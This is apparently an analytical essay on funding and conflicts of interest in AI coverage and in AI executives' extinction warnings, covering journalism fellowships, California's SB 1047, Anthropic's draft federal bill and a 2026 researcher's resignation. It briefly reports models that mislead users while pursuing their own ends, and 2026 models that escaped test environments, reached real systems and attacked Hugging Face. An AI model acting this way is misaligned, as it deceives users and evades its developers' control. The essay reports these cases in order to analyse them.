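The remark about extinction also treats two sources of money as one. OpenAI's grants pay for newsroom technology, and the terms of those programs include no request to write about extinction. The largest donor to reporting on catastrophic risk is a foundation whose money comes from a technology fortune, as does some of the Pulitzer Center's. One of the center's funders is Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar set up and which owns shares in Anthropic.

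Those shares caused a separate dispute in November 2026. On the day Anthropic priced its stock market listing, the Times published an essay on what the company's employees believe, by a writer it had just hired to cover AI for its opinion section. The financial blog ZeroHedge then reported that she had received $50,000 from a residency at Omidyar Network earlier in the year, which the essay didn't disclose. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026) that the network's Anthropic shares were worth more than $55 million when trading opened, and noted that there was no direct evidence of interference. Omidyar Network said its residents have full editorial independence.

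The same organization helps pay Pulitzer Center fellows to investigate data centers and surveillance, subjects unflattering to the AI industry, so the shares alone are a poor basis for predicting coverage.

### Choosing whom to fund

Donors can influence coverage in three ways. They can choose reporters who already care about certain risks, pay for reporting that no newsroom would otherwise do, or steer particular stories. Critics mostly allege steering, which has the least evidence behind it.

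The Pulitzer Center's choices are the easiest to trace. It asks for stories about governments and companies using AI on people, and its fellows write them. It also now requires each fellow to carry out an "impact plan" to get the findings to affected communities and policymakers, and says that earlier fellows' work led to new legislation in Brazil. These plans bring the center closer to advocacy than Tarbell's published rules bring Tarbell. But applicants who propose investigating welfare software presumably already wanted to do so.

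Tarbell's choices are harder to interpret. It says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But in its appeal to donors, it attributed journalists' doubts about transformative AI mainly to their not having engaged with the evidence. If the people who assess applications think the same way, they could mistake a well-informed skeptic for someone who hasn't understood the subject. No one outside Tarbell has the applications, so this is only a possibility.

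Applicants may lean the same way before anyone assesses them. In early 2025 a Tarbell employee advertised the fellowship on a forum for effective altruists, in a post called *The Case for Journalism on AI*. The employee complained that many outlets dismissed talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. When a reader objected that support for journalism shouldn't depend on such views, the employee agreed that skeptical coverage was legitimate. The employee had also insisted in the post that journalism is different from advocacy and that people who only want to broadcast conclusions should do something else.

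Tarbell funds reporting on a broader range of subjects than its critics suggest. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the new program's priorities, which include AI companies' lobbying, AI policy, developments in China, effects on jobs, and AI's potential benefits. Loss of control isn't named, but one priority, reporting on AI incidents, matches the hope expressed in the appeal that journalists will recognize early warnings of larger dangers.

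Tarbell's own newsletter, Transformer, is more committed to a particular view of AI. In its *Editorial standards and ethics*, the editors say they believe there is a real chance of radically transformative AI that brings risks to society as a whole, and that they cover AI "through that lens". They also promise to publish a range of opinions. Transformer's readers can look up its position, but readers of a fellow's article on a newspaper's website have to rely on the newspaper to tell them about the fellowship.

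### Paying for reporting that would not otherwise exist

Outside money matters most where newsrooms are shrinking. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow about a month before announcing major layoffs in October 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. An editor who has to cut staff can keep a reporter on AI for free, but can't get a free reporter to cover school budgets. Tarbell could therefore increase the amount of AI coverage without anyone changing what the stories say.

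*The Case for Journalism on AI* gives an estimate by Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, that about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full time, not counting Tarbell fellows. If the 16 fellows of 2025 were added, they would make up 44% of the total. The estimate is probably far too low, and it comes from an organization that raises money by pointing to a shortage of AI reporters. But even if there were 200 other full-time AI reporters, the fellows would still be about 7% of the total, and they work at some of the world's best-known outlets.

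It is unclear whether those outlets would have found the money themselves. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI and shares many of the donors' worries, praised the fellowship in a review of charities but wasn't sure it needed more investment, because tech reporting was already growing. Tarbell says that 42% of its full-time alumni have moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. That suggests editors valued their work enough to pay for it, though some alumni might have got such jobs anyway.

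### Steering stories, and firewalls

A firewall is a rule that funders have no say over what reporters write. Tarbell has two, one between its donors and its staff and one between its staff and the newsrooms. It also publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires donors to accept the independence of the newsrooms the project supports, and many nonprofit newsrooms follow a similar standard from the Institute for Nonprofit News.

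There is no public evidence that anyone has broken Tarbell's firewalls. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the fellows take direction from the host's editors. Roose said that Tarbell hadn't interfered when Newton worked with it on an earlier project, though Roose was the recipient of a $480,000 grant. Fellows have also criticized Anthropic, which is some evidence against the theory that the company's investors are buying friendly coverage.

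Editorial firewalls don't affect which reporters are chosen or the supply of free labor to newsrooms. They also can't stop fellows from guessing what would please the people who may extend their contracts.

Another problem is that a source can help pay to train reporters who might quote him. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gave Tarbell $10,000 in 2025 after several of its journalists had interviewed him. He said they were better prepared and more accurate than most, and often asked critical questions, which may well be true. Tarbell later returned the donation, along with everything else it had raised through Manifund, because it objected to Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison, a former executive at the center of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

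### Comparing fellows with their colleagues

The only review of what Tarbell fellows write seems to be the Washington Examiner's, which found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics in the 2025 group's articles. It didn't publish counts or compare the fellows with other reporters. Most of its examples are about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy that data centers use. These are mostly present harms or misuse, and any AI reporter might cover them. Only one example, the tendency of some models to pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to loss of control.

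No one appears to have compared Tarbell fellows' stories with those of colleagues who cover AI at the same newsrooms, although Tarbell publishes a list of the stories it has supported. A researcher could collect both groups' articles from the same months, remove the bylines, and have readers sort them by the main risk discussed. If a larger share of the fellows' stories covered catastrophic risk and its regulation, editors might be assigning them stories that colleagues would otherwise have written, because the fellows had just spent three months studying the subject. The researcher would therefore also need to check whether each newsroom as a whole published more on the subject after its fellow arrived.

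Comparing fellows' stories from before and during the fellowship would help to separate selection from steering. If the same fellows had already given 27% of their stories to catastrophic risk before joining Tarbell, 12 points of the 15-point gap would reflect whom Tarbell chose, and at most 3 would reflect the fellowship's influence. With 16 fellows writing 60 stories each, random error would be about 2 points, so a study of this size could detect a 12-point difference but not a 3-point one. Many fellows are early in their careers and have written little, so a second comparison with finalists who narrowly missed a place would be useful. Those finalists went through most of the same selection process but never received the training or the salary.

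Researchers could study OpenAI's grants in a similar way. Lenfest has invited all 11 newsrooms to apply again but expects no more than half to return, so at least six will probably lose the money. They could check whether those newsrooms then become tougher on OpenAI or on local data centers than the ones that keep it. The Seattle Times would be a difficult case because it has received a Lenfest grant and is also a Tarbell partner newsroom.

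## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge that it served AI companies

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and critics soon argued that the warning was good for those companies' business.

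An AI company has far more at stake in how people see AI than a newspaper with a licensing deal does, and its executives speak for it without an editor in between. If an employer's interest shapes warnings about AI, that influence should be easier to find among AI executives than in a newsroom.

### Who signed

The statement followed a longer letter from March, in which more than 1,000 researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause in AI development. Cheddar reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The new statement was 22 words long and no more detailed, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that it left out the call for a pause. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that many people in the field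 had been discussing the danger only among themselves and that he wanted them to acknowledge it openly.

By October 2024 the list had about 690 names. Sorted by the employer that each person gave, they divide roughly like this.

| Where signatories worked | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and public research bodies | 385 | 56% |
| AI companies | 165 | 24% |
| Elsewhere, including officials, charities and other businesses | 140 | 20% |

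About 87 signatories listed Google or DeepMind as an employer, 29 listed OpenAI, 15 Anthropic and 2 Meta. A few of them, including two of Anthropic's 15, also listed a university, and the table counts them under universities.

Some people outside the company group had ties to AI companies. Roger Grosse listed the University of Toronto and Anthropic, and Elad Hazan listed Princeton and Google DeepMind. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the donors behind much of the Tarbell Center's funding, had both invested in Anthropic. Even if 100 of the 525 people outside the company group had ties like these, more than 60% of the list would still have none.

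The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has "Top AI Scientists Warn" in its headline, while the German broadcaster DW emphasized executives in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Both descriptions were accurate. The center also gave executives prominence, since three of the first five names on its page are chief executives. Of the 50 people on the center's shorter list, 20 worked at AI companies.

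Four journalists signed as well, among them DW's chief news anchor.

### What the critics said the companies gained

The charge combines three accusations, from people who had different reasons for making them.

One charge is that talk of extinction advertises the product. Software powerful enough to end the world would presumably also be useful to businesses, and investors may pay more for a share in it. On the day of the statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited the newspaper's technology columnist, Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for an executive like Altman. Merchant was about to publish a book on the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines, so he had a career interest in a different story about AI, about bosses and workers.

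Researchers in AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms and corporate power, also charged that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argued in Scientific American in August 2023 that regulators should concentrate on wrongful arrests, surveillance and discrimination instead of hypothetical catastrophes. They study those harms, and more attention to them would bring their work more grants and authority. Whether extinction talk crowds out other worries depends on how the public responds to it, and the companies could have caused that effect without intending to.

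Finally, critics accused the companies of inviting rules that small rivals couldn't meet. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told a US Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable AI models. The tech writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested that the campaign about AI's dangers might be linked to such requests. He compared it to Facebook's approach, in which the company asked for regulation and then took part in the discussions when legislators wrote the laws. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain.

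Capture of this kind can work through costs that don't depend on a company's size. If a license cost $20 million a year in audits and paperwork, it would take 0.2% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue and half from a start-up with $40 million. The large company could have good reason to lobby for the license, even though it would also have to pay for one.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave this accusation its best-known form a week after the statement. His essay (Andreessen, 2023) has a section on the "Baptists and Bootleggers" of AI, a phrase from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists had moral reasons for supporting laws against selling alcohol, while bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors. SiliconANGLE (2023) explained that Andreessen cast the sincere alarmists as the Baptists and the people who take advantage of the alarm as the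 bootleggers. In his account, the bootleggers were chief executives who hoped that regulation would protect them from start-ups and freely available models.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team and later started several companies, made a similar charge in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI models, which anyone can download.

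Ng's businesses and students build on such models. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, describes Andreessen as co-founder and general partner of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI start-ups. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, which was giving its models away. Rules that raised the cost of releasing a model would have hurt those investments. But the firm had also bought shares in OpenAI, so the argument wasn't aimed only at competitors.

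### The replies

Most signatories had no AI company to protect. Kantrowitz had complained that the center's funding was opaque. One large funder was Moskovitz's foundation, not an AI laboratory, but Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic meant the foundation wasn't entirely independent of the industry. Some academic signatories had a career interest in the subject, but that would explain little about why a climate scientist or a professor of medicine signed.

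The bootlegger argument survives this reply, since it allows for any number of sincere Baptists. It concerns only the executives.

The better reply for the executives is that some of them voiced the fear before they had their AI companies. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. In February 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and OpenAI was founded that December. They can't have invented the fear in 2023 to sell chatbots or obtain licenses. But Altman also said in 2015 that great companies would be created before the end came, so his fear was compatible with building a business from the beginning. Executives can sincerely hold a belief that also helps their companies, and they can choose when to mention it.

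Some signatories gave up money or position. Geoffrey Hinton, the first name on the list, had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed as a member of OpenAI's policy staff, left in 2024 and refused an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticizing the company, even though refusing put valuable shares at risk.

Defenders of the companies also point out that warnings invite costly regulation. They argue that an industry that wanted to be left alone would probably not compare its product to nuclear weapons. That argument holds for regulation in general, but a company may welcome one law and fear another. Altman told the senators that new rules shouldn't burden small start-ups or open-source projects. Someone seeking to exclude them would either avoid saying this or say it to sound reasonable.

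Signing a one-sentence statement with no proposal commits a company to very little, so the signature alone can't show whether the company was frightened or calculating. Its response to legislation is a better test, because a frightened company would act differently from a calculating one.

| Explanation of the warnings | Expected response to binding rules |
|---|---|
| They advertise the product | Keep warning, oppose the rules |
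| They are a way to shut out rivals | Support licenses and fixed costs that small developers can't bear |
| They are sincere | Support rules that slow or expose the company itself |

### What the companies did when California proposed a law

The first serious test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so nearly all start-ups would have been exempt.

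OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had the most to lose from the California bill, opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most prominent academics who signed the 2023 statement, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Signatories of the statement were therefore divided over the bill.

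This is some of the clearest evidence in the case that an employer's interest matters, though it concerns action on a risk rather than the warning itself. It supports the advertising explanation for OpenAI and Google, but not the idea that large laboratories wanted whatever regulation they could get. The bill would have imposed costs on them that their small rivals would have escaped, so a company hoping to use regulation against rivals had no reason to like it.

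Other conduct by OpenAI fits the same pattern. Time obtained documents showing that OpenAI lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the EU's AI law. In 2023, Altman proposed AI licensing to the Senate. By May 2025, after Washington had become much less friendly to regulation, he was telling senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. One would expect that reversal from an executive adjusting to the political climate, but not from one with a steady fear of AI or a steady plan to exclude rivals.

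Anthropic's record is harder to classify. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it on X in December 2026, in an account that 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026) published in Chinese. Amodei concluded early in 2024 that all the large AI companies loathed SB 1047 and that Governor Gavin Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them was neutral. He wrote alternative versions, negotiated with the bill's sponsors and tried to soften the industry's opposition, and he says he nearly succeeded. Anthropic then sent the governor a cautiously favorable letter. According to Amodei, an investor had made mafia-style threats to get the company to oppose the bill outright.

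Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024. Anthropic's amendments had weakened it, and many safety advocates thought the company had been protecting itself. Amodei replies that the original bill had no chance of becoming law. Nobody can check this, because the softened bill failed too. But supporting even the softened bill set Anthropic against most of its industry, which the advertising explanation did not predict.

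SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, required less. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, though Amodei says the company had earlier drafted something stronger and that the bill's sponsors compromised so that at least one other large company would stay neutral. The endorsement was to be expected under both explanations, since a transparency law requires little extra work from a company that already publishes such documents.

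### Political spending

Political spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group.

Andreessen had accused AI executives of wanting regulation to protect them from competition. Two years later, his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were funding the same campaign against regulation. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation isn't strictly OpenAI's, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan by OpenAI's leaders to obtain licenses.

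Anthropic's spending fits the sincere explanation better, but the sum was modest by the company's standards, and customers who worry about safety may prefer a supplier that is seen to care. Amodei argues that the company was also harmed by hostility from parts of the US government. During the fight over SB 1047, Amodei read about the economics of regulatory capture and concluded that it is real in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation made almost no sense. Someone in Amodei's position would be expected to hold that view, so it needs support from what the company asks legislators to do.

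### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that, under the bill's main test, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

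Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the safety advocates' objections:

- Outside evaluators would examine the laboratories, but they could certify themselves, with no license and no federal standard. Companies could then shop for the least troublesome audit.
- To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.
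- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode thought this would probably make it harder to restrict a model than under existing law.

Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Hashim edits Transformer, the Tarbell Center's newsletter, so this is another case of Tarbell-funded journalists criticizing Anthropic.

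Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic, long seen as the safety-promoting laboratory, was on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces Cimino's further defense that the draft only translated part of Anthropic's published proposals into legal language, and that a few congressional offices had wanted to see it. Mowshowitz answered that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for, whatever it would prefer.

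Amodei later took responsibility. The text should not have looked like a complete bill, and it overrode state laws too broadly. Amodei had not personally read it, because the company was not making a major push to pass it.

Amodei argues that court review could make regulation stricter. An agency that can block any model without giving reasons may become careless and approve too much, while one that must justify itself to a judge has to do rigorous work. This is plausible in principle, but the post gives no example of an agency where it happened. Hashim offers a simpler explanation, that the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic and the company wanted protection from it. But someone who sincerely feared both AI and arbitrary officials might also want court review.

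The self-interest explanation predicted two provisions that a sincere fear of arbitrary officials doesn't explain. One would let evaluators certify themselves, which Amodei's post doesn't mention, and the other would take away state courts' power to suspend a dangerous model.

Even so, the draft differed from the scheme Andreessen and Ng had described, because cheap, self-certified audits would hardly keep a small competitor out of the market. It would have protected Anthropic from the government much more than from start-ups. It also conflicted with the company's lobbying. Amodei credits Anthropic with a key role in passing the country's strongest AI law, in Illinois, and Hashim lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the draft would have overridden.

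### The warnings in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models.

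Much of the complaint's opening consists of the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote statements Altman and Musk made before OpenAI existed, and Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They cite a DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the need to keep control over superintelligence. The plaintiffs agree with the companies' claims, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

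Two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. This is weaker evidence than the other items, because companies list such dangers in share offerings partly to protect themselves from suits by investors. Almost any AI company would write something similar, whatever its executives believed.

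If the companies' lawyers argue in this suit that the warnings were exaggerated, they will support what Merchant and Andreessen said in 2023, but if they stand by the warnings, they will help the plaintiffs. Neither explanation predicted this lawsuit, but it shows that talking about extinction can be expensive. A company that warned only for publicity can be expected to say less once its words are evidence against it.

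On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Brockman had previously helped pay for the campaign against state laws.

Someone who had come to fear the technology would propose limits, but so would someone who expected legislators to impose them soon, preferred limits designed by the industry, and had to answer a lawsuit accusing the companies of having no realistic plan. A limit on the most capable models would restrict the leading laboratories more than small ones, so it would be a poor way to shut out rivals. A requirement that companies prove their safeguards work could still shut out small companies later, as they approached the limit.

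Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures on OpenAI's proposed measure and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If those objections are right, a sincere researcher would raise them, but a competitor would also welcome flaws in a rival's plan. The published figures are slightly better evidence of good faith, since Anthropic could have criticized the measure without releasing them.

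Amodei, meanwhile, was asking Congress for rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, objects that Amodei wants the government to impose Anthropic's own proposals on every frontier company, and notes that those proposals have been poorly received elsewhere. This is the charge of regulatory capture, that a company is writing the rules its competitors must follow. But a company that feared AI and couldn't safely slow down alone would also need a law that bound its competitors, so the request alone doesn't show whether the motive is self-interest or fear.

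### Sincere fear and convenient rules

Since 2023, AI company leaders' private conduct has differed enough from their public warnings to justify some suspicion. OpenAI's leaders warned of extinction but fought the first law aimed at preventing it, and Greg Brockman helped fund the campaign against other laws. Little evidence since 2023 supports the claim that they wanted licenses to keep out small rivals. They mostly tried to avoid binding rules, as did Marc Andreessen.

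Employees' actions complicate any judgment about a company as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 people at the leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. Many of them own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Asking for the ability to slow down is a smaller commitment than slowing down, but it would still be an odd request if their fear were a sales pitch.

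The evidence is consistent with Anthropic both fearing catastrophe and preferring rules that suit it. Fear can explain why it wants a law at all, since a purely commercial company could have joined the opposition to SB 1047, and self-interest can explain why the law it drafts lets companies choose their auditors and makes it hard for the government to refuse them. Amodei admits that Anthropic isn't free of bias, but argues that training and releasing models also teaches it things about regulation that outsiders miss. Both are probably true, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether bias or experience is behind a given clause.

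The next laws should make sincerity easier to judge. Amodei has now promised to support mandatory audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, federal rules that mostly leave states free to go further, and waiting periods to slow the process in which AI builds better AI. A waiting period would give a leading laboratory's rivals time to catch up, so it would be hard to mistake for a rule designed to suit Anthropic. If a bill with a strict waiting period comes to a vote and Anthropic lobbies for it without first asking for exemptions, that would be much better evidence of sincerity than a signature on the 2023 statement.

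## A researcher's resignation and the extinction headlines of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's warning about AI, posted on X on September 8, 2026, spread further than any before it. Coxon, 27, had trained AI models for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Unlike the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement, he had no company to run. News organizations with very different stakes in AI covered him in the same week, which makes it easier to compare the possible explanations.

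### The first week

The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about the resignation just before 8 p.m. Eastern time, and Coxon posted within 20 minutes, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative news and opinion site. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake.

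Senior colleagues soon backed him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI follow human intentions. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

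Within days, Coxon spoke to Fox News, CNN, MS NOW, Time, Wired and Axios. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, called the political response bipartisan, but The Daily Wire counted only three Republicans among the 22 governors and members of Congress who responded with calls for regulation.

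The Trump administration was less worried. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning on September 10 as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's planned stock market listing must wait until someone had investigated the claims. President Trump said of concerns about AI, "I don't have any", though he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies before the end of the month.

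The post passed 150 million views within two days. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote for the Associated Press that it had reached more than 100 million people overnight. But X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Nobody seems to have published a count of the articles and broadcasts, which would be a better measure of press coverage.

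Incident databases can't fill the gap. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in one public monitor, lists the resignation itself as an AI incident or hazard. A measure of harm based on such entries would partly measure publicity.

### What reporters could check

Coxon's most famous sentence was about what AI developers believe, so reporters could check it by asking other developers. Hubinger, Marks and a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, broadly confirmed it. But Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, so the 10% estimate doesn't support the earlier date. Hubinger also thought present models posed a low risk and was worried about systems that don't exist yet.

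It is much harder to check whether the developers are right. A media column, Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), described a "tidal wave" of coverage by journalists who "have little idea how serious that threat is". Its argument was that people who cover everything from politics to war can't be expected to know if the experts can't agree. Fox had also put Coxon on the air, so the column was partly about its own network. The description is fair to most reporters, but they can report that experts disagree, and some did. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, told Business Insider that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks, but that he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

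Some AI reporters objected instead to Coxon's vagueness. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that he offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples, and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Coxon didn't claim to have secrets. He told Time, in an interview reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to.

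The most concrete evidence was already public. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. These incidents show that the companies could not fully control their existing models, but they are far from showing that a later model will kill everyone.

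### What Coxon stood to gain

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. Employees must stay six months before they own any, and he left two months too early, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Coxon still has shares in OpenAI. The Daily Wire suggested that he might therefore be making AI sound powerful to sell it. But his post also said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, and a ban would probably cost an OpenAI shareholder a great deal. Karl Bode, a technology journalist, wrote that Coxon had spoken up only after making "a small fortune". That is possible after three years in the industry, but Bode gave no figure.

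The attention may well help Coxon's career. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had told Wired he might write independent commentary or work for an auditing or transparency agency. Wikipedia had an article about him the day after he resigned. But he could hardly have planned on so large an audience, since earlier resignations over safety had drawn a small fraction of it.

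The loss of his Anthropic shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but weaker evidence about the danger itself. Four months is also a short time to judge a company.

### Who promoted the post

The main accusation was that the post was part of a publicity campaign. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reported the researcher Parker Thayer's finding that staff of Encode, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project, which all favor stricter AI rules, had reposted it within 15 minutes. Thayer traced more than $5 million in grants from Jaan Tallinn, the Anthropic investor who also supports the Tarbell Center, to these groups or their affiliates.

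The groups and the fund that advises Tallinn publish the grants on their websites, but Thayer's inference that the groups had coordinated with Coxon is in dispute. People who work on AI policy would have seen the Journal's article before the post appeared, and would have wanted to share it quickly. Tallinn's grants also don't seem to have made the groups loyal to Anthropic, since Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly criticized the company's draft AI bill in October.

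On September 24, Pirate Wires, a news site about technology and politics, reported in a post on X that the public relations firm DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews. The firm represents many prominent AI safety figures. One source said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of halting AI development, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

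Coxon had already given a different account, telling Bret Baier of Fox News that he had not coordinated his resignation with any third party. The two accounts may be compatible. Someone who suddenly gets hundreds of interview requests might hire a firm to handle them, and in that case his answer could have been true when he gave it. The claim about Soares is more damaging because it implies that the firm knew about the resignation beforehand, but it comes from one anonymous source.

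Coxon arranged some publicity by speaking to the Journal before he posted. Whistleblowers often do this, and it doesn't require a firm or a donor.

Some critics went further and claimed that Anthropic was behind the whole episode. Elon Musk called it a "psy op" that people had prepared long before. The Daily Wire accused Anthropic of advertising and regulatory capture, as critics had accused AI executives in 2023. But Coxon accused Anthropic by name of acting irresponsibly, Hubinger admitted that the company had no plan for superintelligence, and a presidential adviser responded by demanding a halt to its listing. A company preparing to sell shares would take a large risk by arranging all that. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate marketing, and a blunder seems more likely.

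The accusers had interests too:

- Musk owns a competing AI company, and has himself put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%. He also controls X, so he could publish data on how the post spread.
- Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, has been an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm with investments in AI.
- Emil Michael's department was in a court fight with Anthropic over safeguards on military uses of its models.
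- The Daily Wire presented the episode as a scheme to help Democrats control AI, a story likely to appeal to its conservative readers.

People who defended Coxon also stood to gain. Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams, whose work looks more important when the public is afraid. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who dismissed the accusations as "conspiracy theories" in his newsletter Obsolete, has a forthcoming book about AI, also titled Obsolete.

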